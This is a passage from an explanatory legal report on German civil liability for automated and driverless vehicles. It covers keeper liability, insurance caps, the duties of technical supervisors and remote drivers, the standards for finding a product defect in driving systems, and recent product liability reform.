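| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to the shuttle | €30,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| Damage to the car | €12,000 | €8,000 | €4,000 |
| Passenger's injuries | €9,000 | €6,000 | €3,000 |
| Total | €51,000 | €34,000 | €17,000 |

The shuttle's keeper therefore receives €20,000 from the car's insurer, and the car's keeper receives €4,000 from the shuttle's insurer. The passenger can demand the whole €9,000 from either insurer, and the two insurers settle the shares between themselves.

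Section 17(3) still allows keepers to raise the old defence of the unavoidable event against each other. If the car had kept a proper distance and its driver had reacted perfectly, its keeper might pay nothing. The shuttle's keeper could not use this defence, because the section excludes accidents that result from a fault in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment.

### Does automation raise or lower the operational risk?

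The shares in the example depend on how much weight the court gives to each vehicle's operational risk. One could argue that automation should increase that weight, because other drivers cannot make eye contact with a machine and may be surprised by what it does. One could also argue that automation should reduce it, because a well-developed system crashes less often than people do.

Neither argument supports a flat adjustment to an automated vehicle's share of liability. German courts count a circumstance against a vehicle only if it contributed to the particular accident. A lorry's weight, for example, counts if it made the impact worse, but not if the lorry was standing at a red light. Likewise, the sudden braking counts against the shuttle, but the mere fact that it was driving itself does not. A good safety record over millions of kilometres does not help the shuttle's keeper either,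 because it is not evidence about this particular stop. If an automated vehicle fails to give way to a driver who has right of way, its keeper should bear about the same share of liability as if a human driver had made that mistake, even though no person was at fault.

It is harder to decide what standard to judge the machine by. An event is unavoidable only if even an "ideal driver" could not have prevented it, and the courts developed that standard with a human driver in mind. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) examines the traffic code, a human driver and the technical average as possible reference points, and also discusses a combined "human-technical" ideal driver.

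The choice of standard can decide a case. Suppose a motorcyclist pulls out from behind a van at night, and a radar sensor detects the motorcycle half a second before any human eye could. Even the best human driver could not have avoided the collision, but a vehicle acting on what it could perceive might have. The second standard seems preferable, because a human driver who happened to know that a motorcycle was coming would also have to act on that knowledge. Better sensors can therefore deprive a keeper of a defence, though such cases should be far fewer than the collisions the sensors prevent.

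### Compulsory insurance and the direct claim

Strict liability does little for the victim if the keeper cannot pay, so the Compulsory Insurance Act (Pflichtversicherungsgesetz) requires keepers to take out insurance that covers themselves, the vehicle's owner and its driver. For Level 4 vehicles, the policy must also cover the technical supervisor. According to a bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government kept the duty to insure dependent on whether road traffic law permits the vehicle's use on the road.

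Section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act (VVG) gives the victim a direct claim against the insurer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the advantage of this claim is speed. The insurer generally has to pay the victim even if the keeper has stopped paying premiums, but then only up to the statutory minimum sums.

Some public bodies do not have to insure their vehicles, which could matter for a city that runs its own shuttles. Under the act, as published by Gesetze im Internet, an exempt keeper without a policy must pay as an insurer would, up to the minimum insured sums.

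### The limits on compensation

Section 12 StVG caps what a keeper owes under section 7. For ordinary vehicles the limit is €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident, and €1 million for all property damage. For damage caused by the use of a Level 3 or Level 4 system, the limits double to €10 million and €2 million. If a business carries more than eight paying passengers, the limit for its liability to them rises by €600,000 for each further passenger killed or injured.

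The higher limits are justified because, when the system was driving, there may be no careless person to claim from, and the victim may have only the capped claim against the keeper. After a conventional accident, someone has usually driven carelessly, and the victim can claim from that person under section 823 without any cap.

If the claims together exceed the limit, each victim receives a proportionate share. If a shuttle severely injures five people and each has a loss of €2.5 million, the claims total €12.5 million, and the €10 million limit gives each victim €2 million. Under the ordinary limit, each would get €1 million. A policy for €100 million would not change this by itself, because a liability insurer owes only what the insured person owes. To recover the remaining €500,000, each victim would have to prove fault or a product defect.

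The parties can also dispute which limit applies. If a Level 3 driver takes control two seconds before impact and swerves into a bus stop, the parties could disagree about whether the automated system or the driver caused the injuries. This would matter only in the rare accidents where damages exceed €5 million.

The minimum insurance may also not cover the keeper's full liability. The minimum sum insured for injuries is currently €7.5 million, which is above the ordinary liability cap but below the €10 million that the keeper of an automated vehicle may owe. Most policies cover much more, so few victims would notice the gap. But a keeper with minimum cover could be personally liable for the difference, and a victim might not be able to collect it.

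### The Justice Ministry's draft of October 2026

A draft law from the Federal Ministry of Justice would close this gap. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig presented the plans on 2 October 2026. According to an agency report in Börse Online, the draft would raise the minimum insured sums to €15 million for injuries, €2.5 million for property damage and €100,000 for purely financial loss. Existing policies with lower cover would adjust automatically when the law takes effect. The ministry expects premiums to rise moderately at most but has not given a figure.

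The draft would also double the ordinary liability caps, to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage, to make up for inflation since 2007. These limits already apply to automated driving. If the legislature leaves the automated limits unchanged, the two sets of caps will be the same, and the parties will no longer need to argue about who was in control during the last two seconds to determine which applies.

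The ministry's third proposal is to treat the keeper and the owner of a leased vehicle alike, as ntv's *Hubig will Kfz-Versicherungen anpassen* (2026) reports. At present, a leasing company that owns a damaged vehicle but is not its keeper generally does not have to accept a deduction for the vehicle's operational risk or its driver's share of the fault. In the plastic bag example, a company that had leased the shuttle to its operator could claim the full €30,000 from the car's side, while an operator that owned the shuttle would get only €20,000. The car's insurer would have to try to recover the extra €10,000 from the operator, which is not always possible and may take a second lawsuit. Under the draft, the leasing company would receive €20,000 from the start. This rule could matter more for automated fleets than for private cars, because such fleets are expensive and therefore obvious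 candidates for leasing.

Finally, the draft would give victims a direct claim against the insurer when the policyholder deliberately uses the vehicle as a weapon. Today these victims usually have to rely on the compensation fund. The proposal covers attacks by policyholders, so it would not obviously help someone injured by a hacker.

The text was still a ministry draft in early December 2026, and no cabinet decision had been reported. Until the Bundestag passes a law, the current caps and insured sums apply.

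### Who falls through the gaps

The person in the driver's seat may have the weakest protection. Section 8 StVG excludes claims under section 7 by anyone who was "active in the operation" of the vehicle, and this has always included its driver. For example, an employee might be using a company car on a private trip when its Level 3 system fails to brake for a stationary trailer, and both the employee and a friend in the passenger seat break a leg. The friend can claim from the employer's motor insurer without proving anything about the system. The employee cannot make this claim, despite having been just as entitled to look away from the road.

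The exclusion rests on the idea that people who operate a dangerous machine accept its risk and can influence it. This reasoning is a rather poor fit for someone who is reading email, so a court could interpret "active" narrowly and let the employee claim. But section 1a(4) still treats that person as the driver, so on the present wording the exclusion probably applies.

The injured driver then has to seek compensation elsewhere. If another vehicle contributed to the accident, its keeper and insurer may be liable. Otherwise the driver can bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, but must prove a defect. Many insurers sell additional cover for the driver's own injuries, and statutory accident insurance helps if the journey was for work.

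Keepers who are hurt by their own vehicles are in a similar position, even at Level 4. Owners who ride in the back of their driverless cars are only passengers, but they cannot claim from themselves, while a paying passenger in the next seat could claim from them. Schwartz treats the protection of injured keepers as a separate issue in assessing the present law. It deserves that attention because private Level 4 cars would make such cases common.

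### Where a Level 4 vehicle may drive

Under sections 1d to 1l StVG, a Level 4 vehicle needs an operating permit from the KBA and may drive itself only in an operating area approved by the authority responsible under state law. The remaining provisions cover matters such as data storage, test permits and exceptions for public services.

The statute does not prescribe what an operating area must look like. The legislature wanted to allow many kinds, from a fixed shuttle route to a whole district. The transport ministry published assessment guidelines in 2024 to keep authorities from applying different standards, but these are only recommendations.

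Section 1e requires the vehicle to be able to drive within its area without constant supervision, obey the traffic rules, and avoid accidents according to statutory priorities. When it reaches the edge of its area, detects a fault, or could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition and switch on its hazard lights. It can then propose a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van.

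The 2022 ordinance, the AFGBV, adds the procedures and the daily work. Together with section 1f StVG, it distributes the duties as follows:

- The keeper maintains the driving system and makes sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The ordinance requires an extended check before each day's operation and a full inspection every 90 days, which is far more than any private motorist does and suits a fleet operator with a depot.
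- The manufacturer must assess the risks and demonstrate that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack for as long as the vehicle is in use. It also supplies the operating manual and offers training. If it discovers that someone has tampered with a vehicle, it has to inform the authorities and act.
- The technical supervisor, a natural person with a technical qualification, assesses the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, deactivates it when necessary, responds to its fault reports and contacts the passengers after it has stopped.

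A victim can prove fault more easily if the keeper or manufacturer has neglected these duties, but the claim under section 7 does not depend on them.

### If the technical supervisor makes a mistake

Suppose the shuttle has stopped behind the van and sends the supervisor a request to pass. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre without noticing an oncoming cyclist on the camera image, and the shuttle hits the cyclist.

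The cyclist can claim from the shuttle's keeper and insurer in the usual way. The cyclist can also claim from the supervisor, but the presumption of fault in section 18 does not apply to someone who does not drive. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain, the supervisor is liable under section 823 of the Civil Code, so the cyclist has to prove a careless breach of duty. The keeper's insurance covers this liability too. A supervisor who is an employee and was only slightly negligent can normally require the employer to pay any remaining cost.

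The vehicle must check every manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and if one would endanger people, it must refuse it and remain safe. In this example the shuttle evidently failed to do so, which suggests that the manufacturer was at fault as well as the supervisor.

The insurers' association GDV has pointed out that the statute leaves open whether the supervisor's fault automatically counts as the keeper's, or whether the keeper can rebut this by showing that he or she chose the supervisor carefully. Within the liability caps this makes no difference to the victim, because the keeper is liable anyway. Above the caps, the victim can still claim from the insurer through the supervisor's own uncapped liability, if the supervisor was at fault. The question therefore matters mainly when the insured sum runs out. A passenger with a contract of carriage is better placed, because the operator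 is liable under contract law for the people it uses to perform the contract.

GDV also objected that neither the statute nor the ordinance clearly defined the supervisor's powers. Section 1f lets the supervisor approve manoeuvres and deactivate the system, but does not provide for the supervisor to steer the vehicle. This affects liability because a person cannot be negligent for failing to do something the law gives them no power to do.

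### What passengers and remote drivers answer for

A robotaxi passenger is neither keeper nor driver and so is not liable under the StVG. Diestel argues that users of autonomous vehicles can still be liable under section 823 BGB, and defines the user as the person who starts the journey, whether on board or not. The user must check the vehicle for obvious defects before it sets off, and must not interfere with the steering or tamper with the vehicle.

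How much this demands depends on the situation. Someone who sends the family car to fetch the children should notice a flat tyre. A customer who boards a robotaxi at the kerb can expect the operator to have checked the tyres that morning, and would have to react only to a glaring defect, such as a door that does not close. Level 4 passengers can also deactivate the driving system at any time. The button is meant for situations such as smoke coming from under a seat, but a passenger who presses it as a joke and causes a rear-end collision is liable for the damage. So is a passenger who opens a door into the path of a cyclist. In both cases the keeper is also liable to the victim.

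A remote driver has much heavier duties. The remote-driving ordinance (StVFernLV), in force since 1 December 2025 and initially limited to five years, covers people who steer a vehicle from a control station using camera images. The law treats this person as the vehicle's driver, so the presumption of fault in section 18 applies. The remote driver must also watch the traffic constantly, since no automated system is driving.

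If the video image freezes and the vehicle runs into a parked car, the remote driver can rebut the presumption by proving that the connection failed without warning and that he or she responded correctly. The keeper still has to pay, because mobile connections drop too often for an outage to count as force majeure.

One employee in a control centre might act as both technical supervisor and driver in a single shift. While the employee only approves a manoeuvre that the vehicle then carries out itself, he or she is a technical supervisor, and an injured person has to prove that the employee was negligent. If the employee takes the controls a minute later to steer the vehicle round an obstacle, he or she becomes its driver and has to prove the absence of negligence. The operator therefore needs a reliable record of when control passed between the vehicle and the employee.

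## When does a crash mean that the driving system was defective?

A person injured by an automated vehicle rarely needs to know why it failed, because the keeper's insurer pays whatever the cause. The cause does matter to a Level 3 driver who breaks a leg in a company car, a victim whose losses exceed the liability caps, or an insurer that wants to recover its payment from the manufacturer. All three generally have to show that the vehicle was defective.

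### Two claims and one concept of defect

German law offers two grounds for a claim against the manufacturer. Under the Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz), the manufacturer is strictly liable for the harm that a defective product causes. Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, it is liable for fault if it breaches its duty to protect people from the dangers of its products. In 2012, Gasser and colleagues found that the fault-based claim had become similar to the strict one and used the same concept of defect. A new Product Liability Act changes some defences and rules of proof, but the test for a defect still centres on the safety that people may expect.

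If a carmaker buys its driving software from another company, the Product Liability Act makes the carmaker liable for the supplier's error, while section 823 makes it liable only if it breached its own duty. Diestel expects this difference to matter little in practice, because the carmaker has the final responsibility for the complete vehicle under section 823 too.

A manufacturer can fail in four ways:

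- In a manufacturing defect, a single vehicle departs from the plan, for example because one radar sensor has a cracked solder joint. Driving software seldom has such defects, since every car receives the same copy. But a bad sensor will slip through sooner or later, so Diestel requires enough redundancy to prevent one failed part from causing serious injury.
- In a design defect, the plan itself falls short, and every vehicle of the type shares the problem. Most errors in driving software belong here.
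- In an instruction defect, the manufacturer does not explain safe use or warn of dangers. For driverless vehicles, Diestel suggests safety videos that give each user the basic knowledge before setting off, and markings that tell other road users when a vehicle is driving itself.
- A breach of the duty to monitor the product happens after the sale, when the manufacturer overlooks a danger or does nothing about it. This duty comes from section 823.

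### The airbags that went off without a crash

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) explained in 2009 how much safety a manufacturer must design into a car. *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a circular from the German statutory accident insurers' association (DGUV), reproduces the judgment.

In April 2003 two side airbags in a BMW 330d inflated by mistake. According to the driver, the car had just gone through a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge. The driver claimed that the airbags had injured an artery in the neck, which led to a stroke. The lower courts dismissed the claim. The appeal court, relying on an expert, found that hard blows to the underbody had produced vibrations very similar to those of a crash. It thought that the state of the art offered no way to prevent the airbags from inflating in such cases, and that improved systems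 would be elaborate and expensive.

The BGH set this judgment aside on 16 June 2009 because the appeal court had not applied the right test, which has several steps:

1. The court asks which safety measures the latest science and technology made possible when the manufacturer put the car on the market. Industry custom does not settle this, because a whole industry can lag behind. But the alternative must be ready for series production, so a concept on the drawing board or still in trials does not count.
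2. It then asks whether the measure was reasonable. The greater the danger, the more the manufacturer has to do, especially where lives are at stake. Production costs, buyers' habits, sales prospects and the ratio of cost to benefit also count.
3. If no available measure removes the risk, the court weighs its nature, extent and likelihood against the product's benefits, to decide whether anyone should have sold the product at all.
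4. If the manufacturer may sell it, it must warn users of dangers they would not know about. Where health is at stake, a serious suspicion is enough to trigger this duty.

The expert had mentioned ultrasonic sensors around the car that could confirm contact with an object before the airbags fired. The appeal court had not established whether these sensors were ready for production or what they would cost, so the BGH sent the case back without finding BMW liable.

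The judges also rejected the idea that BMW could not have known of the danger. BMW had recalled the previous model in 1999 because of the same fault, and believed that new software had fixed it. A manufacturer that wrongly thinks it has solved a known problem cannot call the problem unforeseeable. Similarly, a company that knows its cameras sometimes misread a low sun could not argue after an accident that nobody had predicted this particular misreading.

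### Does unmonitored damage imply a defect?

Four steps led Gasser and colleagues to their conclusion that damage during unmonitored driving points to a defect:

1. The system allows the driver to stop watching, so nobody on board can correct its mistakes in time.
2. The manufacturer must therefore design it to deal on its own with every situation that can arise while it drives. It may return control at a limit, but only with sufficient lead time. A limit that requires the driver to take over immediately is out of the question.
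3. Damage occurs while the system is driving, and neither another road user's fault alone nor the driver's intervention or failed takeover explains it.
4. The remaining explanation is that the system failed in a situation it should have mastered, which makes it defective.

The exception for other road users follows from the principle in German traffic law that people who obey the rules may trust others to do the same until something suggests otherwise. The group applied the same principle to automated cars, so they do not have to allow for every driver who might jump a red light.

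The second premise sets too high a standard for the car. In one possible crash, a deer leaps from behind a hedge ten metres in front of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h, and the collision injures a passenger. Neither the driver nor another road user caused this, so by the group's reasoning the car was defective. Yet no production car could have stopped in time. A car that reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road still hits the deer at about 36 km/h, whereas a human driver, who needs about a second to react, would hit it at the full 50.

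Schwartz likewise argues that nobody may expect absolute safety or anything physically impossible. The vehicle also has to keep traffic moving. If cars slowed to walking pace beside every hedge, they would hit fewer deer, but the roads would be unusable. The deer case can still involve a defect. If competing systems react in 0.3 seconds, but this one takes 0.8 and so doesn't slow down before the impact, the passenger can argue that the delay made the injuries worse.

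The lawyer Herbert Zech, whose view Schwartz discusses, takes the more extreme position that self-driving vehicles are defective by design because their behaviour is unpredictable. Schwartz replies that animals also count as products and behave unpredictably, but the law does not treat every animal as defective. Zech accepts that a legislature can permit self-driving vehicles, but doubts that the constitution would let it permit autonomous ones. His objection matters much less in practice now that Germany has permitted Levels 3 and 4. At the other extreme, some writers would treat software manufacturers more leniently because complex code always contains errors. Diestel rejects this on the ground that unavoidable errors must not cause serious injuries.

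The limits of technology also do not excuse a system that keeps driving beyond them. In Schwartz's example, no vehicle on the market can respond properly to sudden events in heavy snow. A car that crashes in such weather is still defective, because it failed to detect that it had reached its limits and stop driving. Much of the 2012 argument therefore still holds. Damage that occurs during unmonitored driving is good evidence of a defect, but the manufacturer should be able to rebut it by showing that no reasonable design would have prevented the accident. Gasser and colleagues themselves made their conclusion subject to the rules of proof.

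### A human driver, the best system or the whole fleet

If a vehicle does not have to be perfect, a court needs another standard to judge it by. A human driver is the obvious choice, because the software replaces one. Some authors use the average driver, others the ideal driver of section 17 StVG. Schwartz accepts the human standard only as a minimum, because machines do not tire. If systems that react in 0.3 seconds become cheap and normal, it would be absurd to excuse a system that takes one second on the ground that people need that long.

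Machines are also worse than people at some tasks, such as recognising a drifting plastic bag as harmless. Schwartz would not call a car defective for braking in front of one if the reaction was understandable in the circumstances. The simpler a situation is for the software, the more a court can demand. In very complicated traffic, the court may be unable to expect more than human performance.

A comparison with the best system on the market would take into account what machines do well. According to Schwartz, the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner objects that this would make the market leader immune from liability and every competitor automatically liable. A comparison with the market average would avoid this result, but it conflicts with the airbag decision, in which the BGH refused to let industry custom define safety. The decision suggests a better approach, in which the court treats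 the leading system as proof that a safer solution is ready for production and then asks whether the other manufacturers could reasonably have adopted it.

Wagner wants to judge the system rather than the single manoeuvre. According to Schwartz, Wagner starts from the fact that one algorithm steers all the vehicles in a manufacturer's fleet, and he expects it to learn continuously from the data of every vehicle. He therefore treats a single car's behaviour as only a sample of what the system does, and would set a limit on accidents per kilometre for the fleet. If the limit were five accidents per million kilometres, the manufacturer would be liable only once the fleet exceeded it.

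This makes economic sense. An update that prevents fifty collisions and causes two of a new kind is an improvement, but a court that examines accidents one at a time will see only the two it caused.

Schwartz objects that the Product Liability Act refers to the defect of "a product", and that people buy individual cars rather than shares in an algorithm. Under Wagner's limit, the victim of the sixth accident in a million kilometres might be compensated while the victim of the fourth was not, although the same error had injured both. Nobody would excuse a faulty batch of automatic brakes because the manufacturer's other brakes had prevented more accidents than the batch caused. Schwartz also doubts that fleets will learn in real time, because it would be hard to verify that software remains safe if it changes while the car is moving. If each car runs a fixed version between updates, a court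 can examine that version.

These objections are convincing on compensation. The fleet's record is more useful for deciding whether the vehicles should be on the road at all, and Diestel uses it for roughly that purpose in a two-stage test.

The first stage concerns the basic safety of the vehicle type. The average damage cost of the manufacturer's fleet would have to be at most half that of vehicles driven by people, and the highest road traffic authority in the area of approval would calculate and check the thresholds. Diestel derives the figure from a weighing of costs and benefits, given how much damage road traffic causes. The figure is demanding, because a fleet that reduced the damage by 40 per cent would fail even though replacing it with human drivers would hurt more people.

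In the second stage, the court assesses how the vehicle behaved in the particular accident. It compares that behaviour both with that of competing autonomous vehicles and with what it would require of an average human driver. Diestel thinks the court need not use an ideal driver as the standard, because the comparison with other systems already accounts for what machines do better.

### A safer fleet and a mirrored door

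Suppose a robotaxi fleet has driven 100 million kilometres and had 300 accidents, costing €1.5 million. Human drivers would have had 600 accidents over the same distance on the same roads, costing €4 million. One of the taxis approaches two removal workers who are carrying a mirrored wardrobe door across a side street. The driving system mistakes the reflection for open road and does not brake, and the taxi injures both workers. Any attentive driver would have noticed their legs below the door.

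| Yardstick | Question for the court | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average human driver | Would this driver have stopped? | Yes, so the taxi is defective |
| Best available system | Would the leading system have stopped? | Defective only if it would have |
| Wagner's fleet limit | Did the fleet have more than five accidents per million kilometres? | No, only three, so there is no defect |
| Two-stage test, first stage | Did the fleet cause more than half the human damage cost? | No, it stayed below €2 million |
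| Two-stage test, second stage | Did the taxi fall short of competing systems and an average driver? | Probably defective, since an average driver would have stopped |

The two workers should receive compensation because they could do nothing about the software, while the manufacturer can improve it and spread the cost over millions of journeys. Even if the manufacturer has to pay for this accident, the law was right to let the fleet operate, because human drivers would have caused twice as many accidents.

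### A positive balance of risk

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the German transport minister appointed in 2016, wrote in its 2017 report that the state may license automated systems only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risk ("positive Risikobilanz"). If the balance is positive, technically unavoidable risks are in its view no reason to keep the systems off the road.

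This demands less than the first stage of Diestel's test, since any reduction is enough, but it is still difficult to prove in advance. Germany has roughly four road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 750 million kilometres to establish with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. That is more than twice the distance Waymo has reported for its vehicles so far. Injuries and minor collisions can be compared sooner, but at the time of approval the balance is still partly a forecast. The balance is also a total, so it can be positive even if one group, such as cyclists, faces more danger than before.

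The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations took a different approach in the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which it adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. A system must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving reported that the January draft required systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least at the level of a "competent and careful human driver".

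The manufacturer has to demonstrate this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, report on performance after the launch, and equip each vehicle to store safety-relevant data.

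The rules do not express safety as a number. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft set no single performance figure. According to a UN session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on safety management and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

A careful, competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A fleet that met the UN standard should therefore have a positive balance of risk. Whether it would also halve the damage is unknown. Courts can use the standard's wording as a sensible minimum when judging a single accident, but they cannot determine from it whether a particular system should have braked half a second earlier.

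### Does official approval protect the manufacturer?

Approval does not protect the manufacturer from liability. According to Schwartz, the statutory requirements are an absolute minimum, so a vehicle that falls below them is necessarily defective, but one that meets them can be defective too. For example, the StVG requires automated vehicles to obey the traffic rules but does not specify whether a braking reaction of 0.8 seconds is quick enough. An authority also approves a vehicle type before vehicles of that type have encountered most of the situations in which they might fail. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA similarly described the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

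Approval still has some value as evidence. A manufacturer with a thorough safety case can show which hazards it considered and why it rejected an alternative design. The same documents can harm its defence if they show that it knew about the mirrored doors. The manufacturer has a complete defence only if a mandatory rule forced it to build in the defect, which is rare.

### Level 2 and the misuse a manufacturer must expect

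At Level 2, damage does not imply that the system was defective, because the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Gasser and colleagues concluded that the law demands much less of the design of such a system. But the manufacturer has to instruct the driver with particular care, since the design is safe only if the driver knows when to intervene.

A warning in the manual is not always enough, because the manufacturer also has to allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning use that contradicts the instructions but is common or predictable. It is not responsible for abuse, where someone deliberately ignores a limit that they could be expected to know. A driver who starts reading messages after an uneventful hour on the motorway is misusing the system in a predictable way, while one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the hand sensor and climbs into the back is abusing it.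 For the cases in between, Gasser and colleagues listed three factors to consider: how far the manufacturer must expect the behaviour, how much damage it could cause and what a safeguard would cost. They admitted that some uncertainty remains even then.

In 2012 the group demanded clear presentation where no technical safeguard against inattention was available. Cameras that detect a driver's gaze are now in series production. The reasoning in the airbag decision implies that a manufacturer that leaves out an affordable safeguard of this kind can no longer rely on a warning in the manual.

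### "Autopilot" before the Munich courts

Schwartz notes that a manufacturer which promises the safest driving on the market must accept a stricter standard after an accident. The best-known German dispute over such promises concerned Tesla and fell under unfair competition law, not product liability.

The Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-funded body that combats unfair competition, sued Tesla over its order page for the Model 3. The page offered "Autopilot" and "full potential for autonomous driving", and announced automatic driving in towns by the end of the year. The car had a Level 2 system. Tesla pointed to a notice on the page that the driver had to actively supervise the functions. It also cited a survey it had commissioned, in which 98 per cent of respondents did not associate "Autopilot" with a fully autonomous car. Finally, it argued that the Dutch authority had approved the functions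 for the whole EU.

In its judgment of 14 July 2020, published as *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that "Autopilot" suggested a car that could drive fully autonomously. The court prohibited the advertising statements, both individually and together, as they appeared on the page.

Tesla then won most of its appeal. The Munich Higher Regional Court refused to ban the word "Autopilot" because the context on the website showed that the word did not mean autonomous driving, according to Basic Thinking (2022). Tesla lost only on future features, about which it has to be more careful, according to electrive's *Autopilot doesn't keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022). The Federal Court of Justice rejected the Wettbewerbszentrale's complaint on 28 July 2022, which made the appeal ruling final. Tesla could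 therefore keep advertising with "Autopilot" and "full potential for autonomous driving", according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Allowed To Continue Autonomous Driving Advertising In Germany*.

A court could still decide differently after a crash. The appeal court considered buyers who had the whole website in front of them, but someone who rents the car at an airport sees the name on the screen and may never have read it. If such drivers regularly overestimate the system, the manufacturer has to expect this, and a lawful name can still form part of an inadequate presentation.

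### What the manufacturer must do after the sale

The manufacturer's duty to monitor its product continues while the vehicles are on the road. If it discovers a fault, it has to warn users and may have to recall the vehicles or update their software. Diestel points out that the law can reasonably demand more when the manufacturer can connect to the vehicle remotely, since an update or a partial remote shutdown costs far less than a recall to the workshop.

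The law does not guarantee every owner a free repair. In a 2008 case about care beds, the care insurers had their own statutory duty to supply patients with fully working beds, which according to DGUV (2009) largely relieved the manufacturer. The general rule, which the BGH described in the airbag judgment, is that the manufacturer has to take whatever measures are necessary to protect people effectively. A warning letter may be enough when the owner can avoid the danger, but it does not protect a pedestrian in front of a car that misreads mirrors.

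Updates also raise the standard for later accidents. Schwartz argues that each update puts the product on the market again with respect to the corrected functions, so the manufacturer has to meet the expectations that apply on the date of the update. As competitors solve a problem, the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that the problem is unavoidable.

After the accident with the wardrobe door, the robotaxi manufacturer would have to investigate the cause and check whether other vehicles had made similar errors. If it could not correct the software quickly, it might have to restrict where the fleet drives or temporarily take the fleet out of service. If it did nothing and another taxi hit someone carrying a mirror a month later, that person could base a claim on the failure to react, regardless of the fleet's accident record.

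## How can an injured person prove a defect, and what does the new product liability law change?

Suppose a Level 3 company car fails to brake for a stationary trailer on a clear morning, and the employee at the wheel breaks a leg. The employee generally cannot claim under section 7 StVG, so the best hope is a claim against the manufacturer.

Something clearly went wrong, but the injured person will find it much harder to show what. A radar sensor may have been dirty, the developers may have trained the software on too few pictures of trailers, or the code may ignore stationary objects to avoid false alarms. Only the manufacturer has the recordings and the engineers to tell these explanations apart.

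Under the Product Liability Act of 1989, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. German civil procedure gives the claimant few ways to obtain the other side's documents. Under section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court has discretion to order a party to produce a document that either side has referred to, but the claimant must describe the document fairly precisely.

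The courts have eased the burden of proof somewhat. A judge may infer a defect from a typical course of events and, when only the manufacturer knows the facts, may expect it to answer in detail. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and defibrillators, the European Court of Justice also allowed courts to treat a whole series as defective once its abnormal risk of failure was established. This reasoning would suit driving software, since every car of a type runs the same software. But the court relied on how completely heart patients depend on these devices, so a German judge might not extend the reasoning to cars.

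### What the car records

The StVG requires automated vehicles to store some data, and far more at Level 4 than at Level 3.

| | Level 3 (section 63a) | Level 4 (section 1g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is stored | Position and time | Thirteen kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, software version, weather, quality of the radio link and commands from outside |
| When | When control passes between driver and system, when the system requests a takeover, and when it has a technical fault | When the technical supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near-accidents, at unplanned lane changes or swerves, and during disruptions |
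| For how long | Six months, or three years if the car was in an accident | No fixed period for the keeper; the KBA must delete its copy at the latest three years after the vehicle goes out of service |
| Who can obtain it | Authorities that prosecute traffic offences, and anyone who needs it for a claim arising from the accident | The KBA, and anyone who needs it for a claim arising from the accident |

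The injured person requests the data from the keeper, not the manufacturer. At Level 3 the keeper must arrange the transfer, but a private keeper may have to ask the manufacturer for the data, because section 63a does not specify where it must be stored. The three-year period for keeping the data can also be too short, because the time limit for a product liability claim starts when the injured person knew or should have known of the defect, which may be long after the crash.

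For the trailer crash, the record would show that the system took control at 8:14 and issued no takeover request before the impact, which would refute any claim that the employee ignored one. It would not show whether the radar detected the trailer or how the software classified it. The time stamps also may not show whether the driver or the system was in control just before an impact, because UN Regulation No. 157 requires them to be accurate only to within a second.

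The event data recorder, which EU law has required in all new cars since July 2024, also records speed and braking over the last five seconds before impact. It is often the best evidence after a Level 2 crash, to which neither section applies. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also allowed users of connected products to request the data their devices generate. The Act does not cover information the manufacturer derives with its own algorithms, which probably includes the software's interpretation of the scene.

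Even the longer list for Level 4 includes no camera images and no record of which objects the system recognised. After the robotaxi accident with the mirrored wardrobe door, the data would show that the taxi did not brake, but not that it had mistaken a reflection for open road.

### Software as a product, even after the sale

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the Product Liability Directive of 1985, and Germany has to apply it by 9 December 2026. To do this, the Bundesregierung proposed a completely new Product Liability Act in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the act passed that month and that the new rules apply from 9 December. The Bundestag amended the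 bill before passing it, so the promulgated text may differ from the government's draft in places. The amendments could not change much in the central provisions, because the Directive generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than its rules.

The bill treats software as a product whether it runs in a car, on a phone or in the cloud. Lawyers had long disputed whether software without a physical carrier counted as a product. The only exception is free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business. A carmaker that builds such code into its driving system remains liable for defects in that system.

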